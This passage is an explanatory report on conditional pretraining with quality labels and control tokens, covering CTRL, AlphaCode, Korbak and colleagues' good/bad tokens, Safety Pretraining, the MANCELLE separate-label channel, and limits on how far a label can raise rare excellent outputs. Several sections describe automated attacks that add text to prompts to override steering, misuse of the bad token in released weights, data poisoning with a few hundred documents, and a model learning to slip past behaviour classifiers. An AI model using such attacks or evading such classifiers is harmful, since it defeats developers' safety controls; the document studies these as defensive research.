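# Conditional pretraining with quality labels and control tokens

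## Background: how a model learns to associate a label with a kind of text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. Conditional pretraining adds a short label to each piece of that text, so the model also learns which kinds of text go with which labels. A user can then supply a label to get text of the matching kind. A label can record the text's source website, subject, language or quality. People hope that, with quality labels, a model that rarely produces excellent work might produce it routinely when the user asks for the top grade.

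Programming illustrates the difficulty behind that hope. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, sampled up to a million candidate programs for each contest problem. On average, only 0.73% of their largest model's candidates passed the few example tests in the problem statement, and for about 8% of the problems, none of the million candidates did. When the system could submit ten programs per problem, increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million raised the share of problems solved only from 16.9% to 31.8%. Models have become far stronger since 2022, but good answers are still scarce on tasks near the edge of a model's ability.

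### Imitation and the base distribution

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, set out the standard formulation. The probability of a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in real text. To generate, the model samples a token, appends it to the text, and samples the next. The training objective weights every token equally, regardless of the quality of the text, so if clumsy solutions are more common than brilliant ones, the model gives them more probability.

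A model's base distribution is the distribution of outputs it produces without a quality label. Nearly all samples from it are similar in quality, and these are its typical samples. Its tail contains the outputs that the model could produce but hardly ever does. In this report, an excellent output is one from a small, specified set that is better than nearly everything in the base distribution. Such outputs quickly become rarer as they require more correct choices, because the probabilities of those choices multiply. If a solution depends on twenty independent choices and the model makes each correctly half the time, it produces the whole solution about once in a million samples.

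Changing how the model samples does not remove the problem. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, which helps when the best answer is already the most probable. Keskar and colleagues' model, for example, gave Canberra a higher probability than Sydney or Melbourne as the capital of Australia, so random sampling could only make its answer worse. When the best answer is improbable, a lower temperature usually makes the model even less likely to produce it.

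It is also hard to know how unlikely a model's rarest outputs are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a behaviour much rarer than one in n almost never shows up in n trials, so counting cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. That paper studies random inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to random outputs. Researchers are still developing indirect estimates. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to estimate how much probability lies in the region that produces the rare event.

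### What a label changes

Take a corpus of 1,000 solutions to a single programming exercise. A checker has marked 50 of them "good" and the other 950 "ordinary". Suppose also that good solutions tend to begin by sorting the input:

| | Sorts first | Does not sort first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model learns these frequencies exactly. Trained without labels, it sorts first in 13.5% of its solutions, and 5% of its solutions are good. If we retrain it with the word "good" or "ordinary" before every solution and start each generation with "good", it sorts first 80% of the time, and all its solutions are good. The model now conditions on the label, which in the notation of Keskar and colleagues means it has learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c, instead of p(x).

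Both models trained on the same solutions. The unlabelled one learned a mixture of 5% good and 95% ordinary solutions, and must infer which kind it is writing from what it has written so far. If it sorts first, the probability that it is writing a good solution rises from 5% to 40/135, or about 30%. If it does something else, the probability falls to 10/865, or about 1%. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of mixture for a corpus that combines Wikipedia with the discussion site Reddit. An unlabelled model must infer the source from the preceding text, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make it continue in that style. A labelled model receives the source as an input, so it doesn't need to infer it.

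The model can also be used to infer a code from a text. It assigns the text a probability under each code, and Bayes' rule then gives the code that fits best. Keskar and colleagues used this to find which part of the training data a sentence most resembled. For "Global warming is a lie." the top-ranked source was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, it was a forum for simple explanations. The model has learned a correlation between codes and wording that is sometimes sensitive to small changes, and Keskar and colleagues caution that it involves no notion of whether a statement is true.

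A label teaches the model something only where it adds information about the coming text that the context doesn't already provide. According to Castillo and colleagues, the label can reduce the average prediction error by exactly the amount of this added information. At the first line of a toy solution, the label adds a lot. Ten lines in, the code itself usually shows which kind it is, so the model gains little from the label. Castillo and colleagues therefore spliced segments of their training documents, which made the text less predictable from its context and pushed the model to rely on the labels.

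Unlike the toy model, a real model is given exercises that were not in its corpus, and experiments are needed to show whether what it learned about "good" exercises carries over to them. A real model trained only on labelled text may also do badly without a label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it. A model trained this way throughout scored 28.8 on a set of hard school science questions when tested without an address, against 42.7 for a model with ordinary training. To remedy this, they left out the addresses for the last 10% of training.

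### Labels, control tokens and labellers

A quality label marks a text as good by some scorer's measure. The control token is the word, phrase or special symbol that represents the label in the model's input, during both training and generation. The labeller is the person or system that assigns the label. In AlphaCode, the label is correctness, the control token is the phrase "CORRECT SOLUTION" at the top of the problem description, and the labeller is a set of tests that run each program and compare its output with the expected output.

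A model learns what a token means from the texts that accompany it in training, so the token's wording matters relatively little. Gao and colleagues replaced web addresses with meaningless hashed strings and concluded that the label mainly serves to group documents by source.

Many labels describe something other than quality. The four-line AlphaCode header gave the problem's difficulty rating, tags for the likely method, the programming language, and whether the solution was correct. Only the last line rated the quality of the text. When Li and colleagues generated programs, they always asked for a correct solution, but for variety they chose difficulty ratings and method tags at random and split the samples evenly between Python and C++.

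Some labels look like grades of the text but measure something else. CTRL was trained on Amazon reviews labeled with the customer's score for the product. Prompting it with "Rating: 5.0" yields praise, such as for a hair cream, and "Rating: 1.0" yields a complaint, such as about a phone case, but the complaint may well be better written. Source labels are more ambiguous, because sources differ in quality. If a prompt starts with an encyclopedia's web address, the model imitates the encyclopedia's habits, including its care, even though nobody graded the articles.

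A label also differs from an instruction in a prompt, even when the wording is identical. If a user types "write an excellent solution" to a model trained without labels, the effect depends on what tended to follow such words in the corpus, which might be homework requests and mediocre replies. The phrase "CORRECT SOLUTION" works in AlphaCode because the training procedure consistently attached it to programs that had passed a check. Still, an ordinary control token is part of the same sequence as the rest of the text, and later text can counteract it. Castillo and colleagues regard that shared sequence as a weakness, and built a model in which the labels enter through a separate channel that the text cannot alter.

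### From control codes to quality labels

The idea comes from both text generation and reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from numerical rewards. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a text-generation model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text. They took their control codes from structure that the text already had: the domain (Wikipedia, reviews, a particular Reddit forum), the web address, or a task such as translation. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) reports around 50 codes. Nobody had to judge the text, which made the labels easy to produce but limited what they could express.

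Researchers in reinforcement learning reached a similar design in the same year, with reward as the label. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that an attempt that earns a mediocre reward is still a perfect example of how to earn that reward. They therefore trained a policy, the rule by which a system chooses actions, on all attempts together. In one version they conditioned it on the total reward that followed, and in the other on the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual result from that situation. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, conditioned on a desired reward together with a time limit. Any stretch of past behaviour can be labelled afterwards with the reward it earned and the time it took, so a single run of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million labelled examples. Srivastava,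 Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, tested the scheme and found it competitive with established algorithms on some tasks.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The model conditions on the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards still to come, and after each step the user subtracts the reward just received from that target. In the paper's illustration, the model was trained only on random walks on a small graph, with a penalty for every step short of the goal. When conditioned on the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths. In principle, such a model contains a family of policies, one for each target return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) is a recent attempt to make the target steer behaviour as intended.

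*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) brings the two lines of work together, drawing on both CTRL and Decision Transformer to condition a language model on reward quantiles. The model writes continuations, a scorer rates them, and the procedure sorts the pool by score into equal groups (five in the toxicity experiments), each with its own token. The model trains on all the groups, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. It then writes new continuations under the top token, and the cycle repeats. Before this training, a GPT-2 model produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for 52% of test prompts, and afterwards it did so for 3.5%. Because the groups are relative, the top token marks the best of the current pool, and its standard rises as the pool improves.

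Quark and AlphaCode added their labels after ordinary pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used quality labels during pretraining itself, with one token for good text and one for bad. In May 2023 the open-data organisation LAION published Rallio's *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, which conditions on descriptive tags and a brief synopsis. A labelling model writes both after reading about 2,000 words of the document. Rallio showed that tags alone could make the resulting model act as a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot, with no instruction training. Despite the title, the released models were existing models trained further on tagged text. Castillo and colleagues have since expanded the set of labels to 844 units of meaning, which they extracted from another model's internal activity and attached to each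 short segment of text.

The discussion so far leaves open how common a quality label can make excellent outputs. Suppose that one of the 50 good solutions in the toy corpus is outstanding. The label raises the model's chance of producing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, which is a large gain, but the outstanding solution is still far from typical. AlphaCode's results hint at a similar limit. When Li and colleagues added the correctness label to a smaller model, along with an auxiliary task of predicting correctness, the share of problems solved rose from 6.8% to 10.6% with a thousand samples per problem, but only from 22.4% to 23.2% with a million. The label may mostly have increased the frequency of solutions that the model could already produce given enough samples.

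What the model learns "good" to mean also depends on how the 50 solutions were labeled. If the checker had looked for tidy formatting instead of correctness, training would have run the same way, and "good" would have come to mean tidy. Even tests meant to check correctness can mislabel programs. Li and colleagues inspected by hand a sample of programs that had passed the original tests in their dataset and found that 62% were wrong. Adding many more tests reduced that figure to 4%.

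## Pretraining with good and bad tokens

The simplest quality label has only two values. Korbak and colleagues marked nearly every sentence of a pretraining corpus as good or bad, trained small language models on the labeled corpus, and then generated text conditioned on the good token. They also tested four other ways of using the scores behind these labels, so their experiment shows what labeling adds over alternatives such as deleting the bad text.

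### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split each document into segments: sentences for ordinary text, lines for Python code.
2. Score each segment with an automatic scorer.
3. Compare the score with a threshold. Put the good token in front of the segment if the score reaches the threshold, and the bad token if it doesn't.
4. Train a new model on the whole labelled corpus with ordinary next-token prediction, bad segments included.
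5. To generate, supply the marker that opens a new document, then the good token, and sample from there.

CTRL and similar models were trained with one label per document. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence or line worked substantially better. They also left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no loss in quality.

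The control tokens are part of the training text, so the model learns to predict them too. After a good sentence, it might write the bad token and then a sentence to match. To prevent this, the researchers blocked tokens during generation by setting their probability to zero. For offensive language and personal information, they blocked both tokens, so the good token appears only once, at the start. For Python style, they blocked only the bad token. The model could then write the good token before each new line, and the researchers deleted those tokens afterwards. When they tested whether programs worked, they blocked both tokens.

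The threshold determines which segments count as good. According to one of the paper's authors, only about the safest 5% of sentences received the good token, and the rest received the bad one. That figure probably describes the offensive-language task, because the other two tasks used a threshold of zero, where a segment was good if the scorer found no fault in it. With a 5% cutoff, most of the sentences marked bad must have been harmless.

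### What the good token changed

All the models used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the amount that scaling laws recommend for that size. Two of the three tasks used text from the Pile, a large public collection of varied writing, and the third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. For offensive language, a classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic. For personal information, a detector counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. For Python, a checker counted violations of PEP 8, the language's style guide. The same scorers later graded the models' output, so the results show how well each model satisfied the scorer for its task.

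The average offensive-language score across 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about thirteen times lower. The score kept falling throughout training, with no clear sign of levelling off. But 0.0141 is already low, and most of what the ordinary model wrote was inoffensive, so the label reduced a fault that was already rare. Making rare, excellent text common is a different task, in which the possible gain is limited.

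The researchers also tested whether they could introduce labels late in training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and trained them on labelled text for the rest. On personal information, measured as detected items per character, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half, and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The paper variously gives the length of the shortest run as 300 million, 330 million and, in one place, 3.3 billion tokens. The last figure must be a mistake, since a tenth of the training budget is about 330 million tokens.

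These results favour early labelling, but models with labels from the start also saw two to ten times as much labelled text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of amount. The late runs were also at a disadvantage because adding two unfamiliar tokens to a trained model made its output worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens of further training, nearly a third of the shortest run. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning as the late stage, but left it out because their results were not competitive. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how conditional pretraining compares with the reinforcement learning that developers use in practice.

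The results for Python were less favourable. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, every method that used the style scores did worse than ordinary pretraining, though filtering caught up when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering and two weighting methods matched or beat conditional training. The good token marked tidy formatting, so there was little reason to expect it to produce more working programs.

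Conditional training also made the samples' vocabulary somewhat less varied. It did not noticeably increase repetition within a sample, and none of the methods caused a collapse in variety.

### Labels compared with filtering and weighting

The alternatives differ in what they do with low-scoring text. Filtering drops any document whose average score is below a threshold, then repeats the remaining documents until the model has trained on the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training keeps the low-scoring segments but trains the model to give their tokens less probability. Reward-weighted regression trains on every segment and weights its loss by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β controls how much the score matters. Advantage-weighted regression does the same but first subtracts the model's predicted score from R.

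To see what each method did to general ability, Korbak and colleagues trained the finished models further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The averages were:

| Method | Use of low-scoring text | GLUE, offensive-language models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Imitates it | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Imitates it after the bad token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
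| Filtering | Discards it | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Makes it less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage weighting | Imitates it with less weight | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | Imitates it with less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training offered the best overall trade-off between quality and similarity to GPT-3, a stand-in for general ability. It was the only method that was not beaten on both measures in any of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced offensive language but barely improved scores on the other two tasks.

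The weighting methods reduced faults only slightly, apparently because the formula still trains the model to imitate toxic sentences. An offensive-language score is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, so it lies between −1 and 0. With the chosen β of 1, a sentence that is certainly toxic has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, against 1 for a harmless sentence. The weighting methods' poor GLUE results on this task may be partly due to batch size. Both methods used batches sixteen times larger than the other methods did, and so made far fewer updates. On personal information, they used ordinary batches and lost much less on GLUE.

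Filtering is the closest alternative to labelling, and in principle both target the same distribution. In the toy corpus of 1,000 programs, a filter would leave only the 50 good ones. A model that learned their frequencies exactly would write just as the labelled model does after "good".

Real models have limited data, and most of what they need to learn is common to good and bad text. An ordinary program teaches the syntax of a loop as well as an excellent one does. A model trained with labels can learn syntax from all 1,000 programs and use the label only to learn how the two groups differ, while a model trained on filtered data has to learn everything from the 50 that pass the filter. According to an author, the filter in the experiment kept the best 25% of documents, so the model trained on them went through the same text about four times. The filter also removed whole documents, so it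 discarded good sentences along with bad ones.

A filtered model also lacks examples of what to avoid. An offensive prompt is unlike anything in its training data, so its continuation is hard to predict. The labelled model has seen offensive passages and good sentences that follow them.

Even so, filtering had the lowest rate of Python style violations and the better HumanEval result, possibly because a filter selects whole files. A file with few style violations probably has a careful author, whose code may be better in other ways too, while a label on a single line reflects little beyond that line's formatting. The HumanEval result also casts doubt on similarity to GPT-3 as a measure of ability, because the filtered model was the least similar to GPT-3 on Python, yet its programs passed more tests.

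### Larger models and commercial use

Two other projects compared filtering with labels in larger models. In the NVIDIA project *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They cut the corpus into 2,000-token samples and put a plain-English label, such as "This is a non-toxic post", in front of about 35% of them. With the non-toxic label in the prompt, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by 61%, to 0.14. Filtering reduced it by 17%.

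The gap is large, but the label set a much stricter standard than the filter. The filter removed only samples with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, about 4% of the corpus, while the non-toxic label went to samples below 0.1. Most of the benefit also depended on supplying the label at generation. Without it, the average reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points smaller. The labelled models were slightly better than the ordinary one at detecting offensive text, which fits the idea that labelled examples of bad text teach a model to recognise it.

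In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and marked only the harmful text. They rated passages for safety and inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of token positions in the unsafe ones. Tagging 3% or 10% of positions worked less well.

The system also uses the tag differently during generation. It extends several candidate continuations at once, rather than starting from a good token, and checks how probable the warning tag is as the next token after each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest. The tag never has to appear in the output, because its probability serves as a running estimate of danger.

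The developers trained the model to refuse harmful requests, then trained it further on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals. The main measure was how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards. With ordinary web data, the rate was 38.8%. Training only on the safest text raised it to 43.8%, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the model never having been exposed to unsafe patterns. Adding rewritten versions of harmful text that explain its context lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding material on why the content is harmful lowered it to 20.0%. With the tags and the new search procedure, it fell to about 8%.

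When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during later finetuning, harmful requests succeeded about 30% of the time. They conclude that tags need to be present from the start. This agrees with the earlier experiment on late labels, but the model with late tags seems to have had standard pretraining, without the rewritten text and refusals that had already lowered the rate to 20%, so timing may explain only part of the difference.

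Google has used the method in commercial models, though it has published little about how. Korbak and colleagues report that PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model, achieved good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, reviewed data practices and found too little detail in Google's account for anyone to reproduce the method. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) both list "conditional pre-training" among the models' safety measures, but neither describes the labels or measures their effect. Both also list dataset filtering, so Google apparently treats the two methods as complementary.

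### When the surrounding text pulls the other way

The Gemini 3 Pro card lists two main remaining risks: prompts that get around the model's safeguards, and possible deterioration over long conversations. In both cases, text in the model's context works against the behaviour its developers intended. A good token has the same problem, because it is a single token at the start of what may be a very long text.

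Korbak and colleagues tested this with an automated attacker. Over ten rounds, a second language model wrote prompts intended to provoke a fault, using its most successful earlier prompts as examples. The good token preceded each prompt. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times lower than ordinary models on offensive language and personal information. On personal information, the attacker needed ten rounds to raise the score to the level it reached in one round against a model that had labels only late in training. But the scores kept rising each round, with no clear plateau by the tenth.

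Judging by the most damaging single prompts, the label seems weaker for personal information than for offensive language. The worst listed prompt for offensive language had an average score of 0.96 with the ordinary model and 0.16 with the conditional one. For personal information, the conditional model did worse, at 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. The comparison is rough because these are single prompts from separate searches. But the prompts that worked against the conditional model were runs of nearly identical email addresses, which make another address the obvious next item, and the label apparently had little influence against such a strong pattern.

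Training does little to prepare the model for this kind of conflict. The scorer labels each sentence based on its text, so every sentence with the good token is good by the scorer's standard. The model almost never sees a good token followed by obviously bad text, and no examples show it which of the two to follow.

### A separate channel for labels

Castillo and colleagues tried to solve this problem by changing the architecture. Their model, MANCELLE-3B, consists of two networks of equal depth and width: an encoder that processes the labels and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder draws on the encoder's output through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one network look up information in another. The encoder cannot look up information in the decoder, so the text does not change how the model represents the labels. The decoder receives a new set of labels for each segment of about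 256 tokens, which keeps the labels close to the text they apply to, even when the text is long.

The labels describe a text's content and manner, such as its subject or tone, but don't grade it. The researchers produced them by running each segment through Google's Gemma 3 model and recording which of 65,536 internal features became active. They discarded features that were hard to interpret or that fired too often or too rarely, and grouped the rest into 844 units. A label set can mark each unit as present or absent, or leave it unspecified.

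During training, MANCELLE also learns to predict the labels of the next segment. When it generates without guidance, it uses those predictions as labels. To steer it, a user blends the predictions with the desired labels at every segment. The desired labels can come from example texts or from a one-sentence description, which a small additional component translates into the 844 units.

In the main test, a judge model rated how clearly a requested concept appeared in each reply, on a scale from 0 to 2. MANCELLE-3B scored about as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, two stronger models of similar size that were given the request in the prompt. It had trained on less than 5% as many tokens, and its replies were worse overall. Attackers then added text to the user's message to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. After an automated search for such text, MANCELLE-3B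 kept about 90% of its original concept score, compared with 26% and 19% for the two stronger models.

A harder comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an older model that the researchers finetuned on MANCELLE's own steering examples:

| Model and form of control | Score kept after automated search | Concepts removed by a trained attacker | Score kept after attack with access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
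| MANCELLE-3B, labels from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia-2.8B, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia-2.8B, list of labels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

The attacker in the third column is a model trained by reinforcement learning to write disruptive text. In the last column, the attacker can use the target model's internal calculations to optimise its input. The bottom row is the most informative because its model received the same kind of labels in its ordinary text stream, and they lost much more of their effect under attack. But that model also saw the labels only in finetuning, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the separate channel. Before any attack, Pythia with the instruction in its prompt followed requests more strongly than MANCELLE.

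Castillo and colleagues also trained a 412-million-parameter version and compared it with a conventional model of almost the same size, trained with the same data and recipe. After each attack, the version with the separate channel had a concept score between 1.25 and 1.50, while the conventional model scored at most 0.83 with whichever control method held up best. This is stronger evidence for the approach as a whole, because differences in training data cannot explain the result.

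The protection covers only the text input. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internal layers can weaken the steering about as much as in other models. MANCELLE also predicts some of its own labels from what it has written so far, so an attacker might be able to weaken the steering indirectly with text that changes those predictions. The researchers expect this to require access to the model's internals.

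MANCELLE-3B also did worse than the finetuned Pythia on two benchmarks. It scored 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and solved 14.0% of HumanEval problems against 15.2%. It did slightly better on one set of science questions. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to repeated data, since the model went through its 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. That repetition kept labelling down to 5–10% of the computing budget. Labelling enough text to train for the same length without repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. A good-or-bad label from a small classifier takes far less computation, but whether it would work as well in a separate channel is unknown, because the tests only involved requests for concepts, not for better work.

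### The bad mode

A model that learns to write good text after one token also learns to write bad text after the other. According to one author, the models from the original experiment tended to produce toxic text after the bad token, but not always, because that token also marked a lot of harmless text. The team had not systematically compared the models' capabilities with each token.

An ordinary model can also imitate offensive text, but the bad token gives users a short and reliable way to make the model produce it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can reject the bad token in prompts and block it during generation. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can use the token.

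One informal proposal is to delete the bad token from both the vocabulary and the parameters before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover the numerical input that represented it. Another is to suppress the corresponding direction in the model's internal activity. Either step would make misuse less convenient, but the model would keep most of what it learned from the bad text. The automated attacks on the original models partly succeeded even though the researchers had blocked the bad token throughout. The optimised inputs in the MANCELLE experiments also show that an attacker with access to the parameters can search for a useful input without knowing any token.

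Removing the bad text from training would go further, but it would also remove examples that help a model recognise such text. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, the model trained only on the safest text was easier to misuse. Developers who keep the text can use what the model has learned about it as a warning. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post that builds on the original experiment, proposes tags for many kinds of behaviour, including deceit, anger and power-seeking. The operator would choose which tags to ban in each setting, for example allowing the anger tag in a novelist's assistant so it could write an angry character, but banning it in a customer-service system. The system would record a banned tag's probability before setting it to zero, because a sudden rise would suggest that the conversation was pushing the model towards that behaviour.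 The search procedure in *Safety Pretraining* already uses the same signal to choose between continuations.

The post acknowledges several limits. Each behaviour needs a classifier accurate enough to label a whole pretraining corpus, and changing the set of tags requires pretraining again. The tags cover only behaviour that people have shown in writing, or something close to it, so a highly capable system might find harmful strategies that no tag describes. Skilled attackers can probably also find inputs that the model fails to tag. The post also warns against using the classifiers' outputs as a reward in later training, because the model could learn to produce bad behaviour that the classifiers miss.

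## How far a label can raise the chance of an excellent output

The experiments described so far mostly used labels to make bad text rarer. Making excellent text common is harder, mainly because the share of training data that carries a label limits how far that label can raise the chance of an excellent output. Except where a source is named, the derivations and numerical examples are this report's own and use Bayes' rule. Until the last part of the section, they assume a model that has learned exactly how texts and labels go together in its training data.

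### The ceiling on lift

Let E be a set of excellent outputs and t a label. P(E) is the share of all documents that belong to E, and P(t) is the share that carry the label. There are two ways to write the share of documents that are both excellent and labelled:

P(E | t) × P(t) = P(t | E) × P(E)

Dividing both sides by P(t) gives Bayes' rule:

P(E | t) = P(E) × P(t | E) / P(t)

Lift is the probability of an excellent output with the label divided by its probability without the label, which equals P(t | E) / P(t). The numerator is the share of excellent documents that carry the label. It is at most 1, so the lift is at most 1/P(t).

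A label that covers 5% of the data can make excellent outputs at most 20 times as common, and only if every excellent document carries the label. If the labeller misses half of those documents, excellent outputs become only 10 times as common. A 20-fold increase would raise the probability of an excellent output from one in a million to one in 50,000.

Lift comes from data mining, where analysts use it to judge how strongly one item in a database predicts another. Its possible range differs from rule to rule, so *Standardising the lift of an association rule* (McNicholas, Murphy and O'Regan, 2008) rescales it by its upper and lower bounds. Comparing labels requires the same caution, because a lift of 20 is the maximum for a 5% label but only a fiftieth of the maximum for a 0.1% label.

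Selection is often easier to measure in bits, the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of outputs that a rule keeps. A 5% label provides 4.3 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses the same scale for optimisation in general, based on how improbable it is that a random choice would do at least as well. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a one-in-a-million solution takes 19.9 bits, but objects that it is unclear what counts as a random try. For a language model, a natural choice is to count one sample from the base distribution as a try. The 5% label then supplies at most 4.3 of the 19.9 bits, and at least 15.6 must come from elsewhere.

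| Share of documents with the label | Highest possible lift | Bits of selection | Best case for a one-in-a-million output | Labelled documents in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 1 in 500,000 | 500 million |
| 20% | 5 | 2.3 | 1 in 200,000 | 200 million |
| 5% | 20 | 4.3 | 1 in 50,000 | 50 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.0002% | 500,000 | 18.9 | 1 in 2 | 2,000 |

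All these shares depend on the prompt. When a user supplies a programming problem, the relevant P(t) is the share of solutions to that problem that carry the label. Suppose the label "correct" covers 5% of all solutions but only one in a million solutions to the hardest problem. The ceiling for that problem is a million, and a model that had learned the label exactly would always solve it. A relative label, such as "among the best 5% of solutions to this problem", has a ceiling of 20 for every problem.

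By this reasoning, absolute labels look much better, but the corpus may not contain a correct solution to the hardest problem, and the model then has to extrapolate from easier problems. AlphaCode used an absolute label for correctness, and the label barely increased the share of problems solved with a million samples per problem.

### Labels for very rare outputs

The formula can also be used to find how rare a label must be to reach a given lift. For a one-in-a-million output to make up half of all labelled samples, the lift must be 500,000, so the label may cover at most two documents in a million. In a corpus of a billion documents, the label could cover all 1,000 excellent documents and at most 1,000 others.

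Whether a model can learn a label from 2,000 documents depends on how complicated the pattern is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn to connect a rare phrase with one simple behaviour from a few hundred documents, regardless of the size of the corpus. Excellence is a far less uniform pattern. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model called BabyBERTa needed a few hundred examples to learn a simple rule and thousands to learn a more complex one about word order. By that standard, 2,000 documents might be enough to teach a single regularity of style, but a superb proof and a superb obituary may have no such regularity in common.

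The label's share of the corpus may matter as well as the number of examples. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing until the biographies made up roughly 30% of the mixture. At 20%, it still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces prediction error the most, which leaves little for rare material. Larger models had lower thresholds.

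Those experiments tested memory for facts. Using a label may take much less capacity, because the model needs to learn only what distinguishes the labelled documents. But training gives it very little incentive to do so. Knowing a document's label can reduce the average prediction error by at most the label's entropy, which is 0.29 bits per document for a label on 5% of documents and 0.00004 bits for a label on two documents in a million.

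Developers can strengthen the incentive by repeating the labelled documents during training. Because the user supplies the label at generation, its effect depends on the share of labelled documents that are excellent, and repetition leaves that share at half. Gu and colleagues improved recall in a similar way, by training on a random subset of the biographies or rewriting them more compactly, so that each fact appeared more often. With only 2,000 labelled documents, though, heavy repetition could lead the model to memorise them instead of learning what makes them good.

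When Castillo and colleagues chose labels for MANCELLE, they dropped features that fired on fewer than 0.001% of text segments, or one in 100,000. A feature at that cutoff is still five times as common as the two-in-a-million label, and the final labels were more common still because they grouped the remaining features.

### Mistakes by the labeller

Very rare labels are also hard to assign accurately. Let s be the share of excellent documents that the labeller recognises, and f the share of ordinary documents that it wrongly labels excellent. Then:

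P(E | t) = s × P(E) / [s × P(E) + f × (1 − P(E))]

Suppose a billion documents include 1,000 excellent ones. A labeller recognises all of these but also labels one in every 1,000 ordinary documents "excellent", so it is right about 99.9% of all documents. About a million ordinary documents get the label, and only about one labelled document in 1,000 is excellent. A model trained on these labels will reproduce that proportion.

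This is the base-rate effect, familiar from medical screening for rare diseases. When excellent documents are much rarer than the labeller's mistakes, the lift cannot be much more than 1/f, here 1,000. The labeller already catches every excellent document, so it can improve only by mislabelling fewer ordinary ones. For half of the labelled samples to be excellent, it would have to mislabel only about one ordinary document in a million.

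A second check can help, and it only needs to cover the documents that passed the first. In the example, an expert or a slower model would read about a million documents instead of a billion. If the second labeller also passes one ordinary document in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 1,000 ordinary documents remain alongside the 1,000 excellent ones. But two judge models with similar training are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If the second labeller repeats half of the first's mistakes, about 500,000 ordinary documents remain, and only one labelled document in 500 is excellent.

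### Removing bad text takes less selection

The same formula is much more favourable when the aim is to get rid of something. For a bad class B and a label g for acceptable text:

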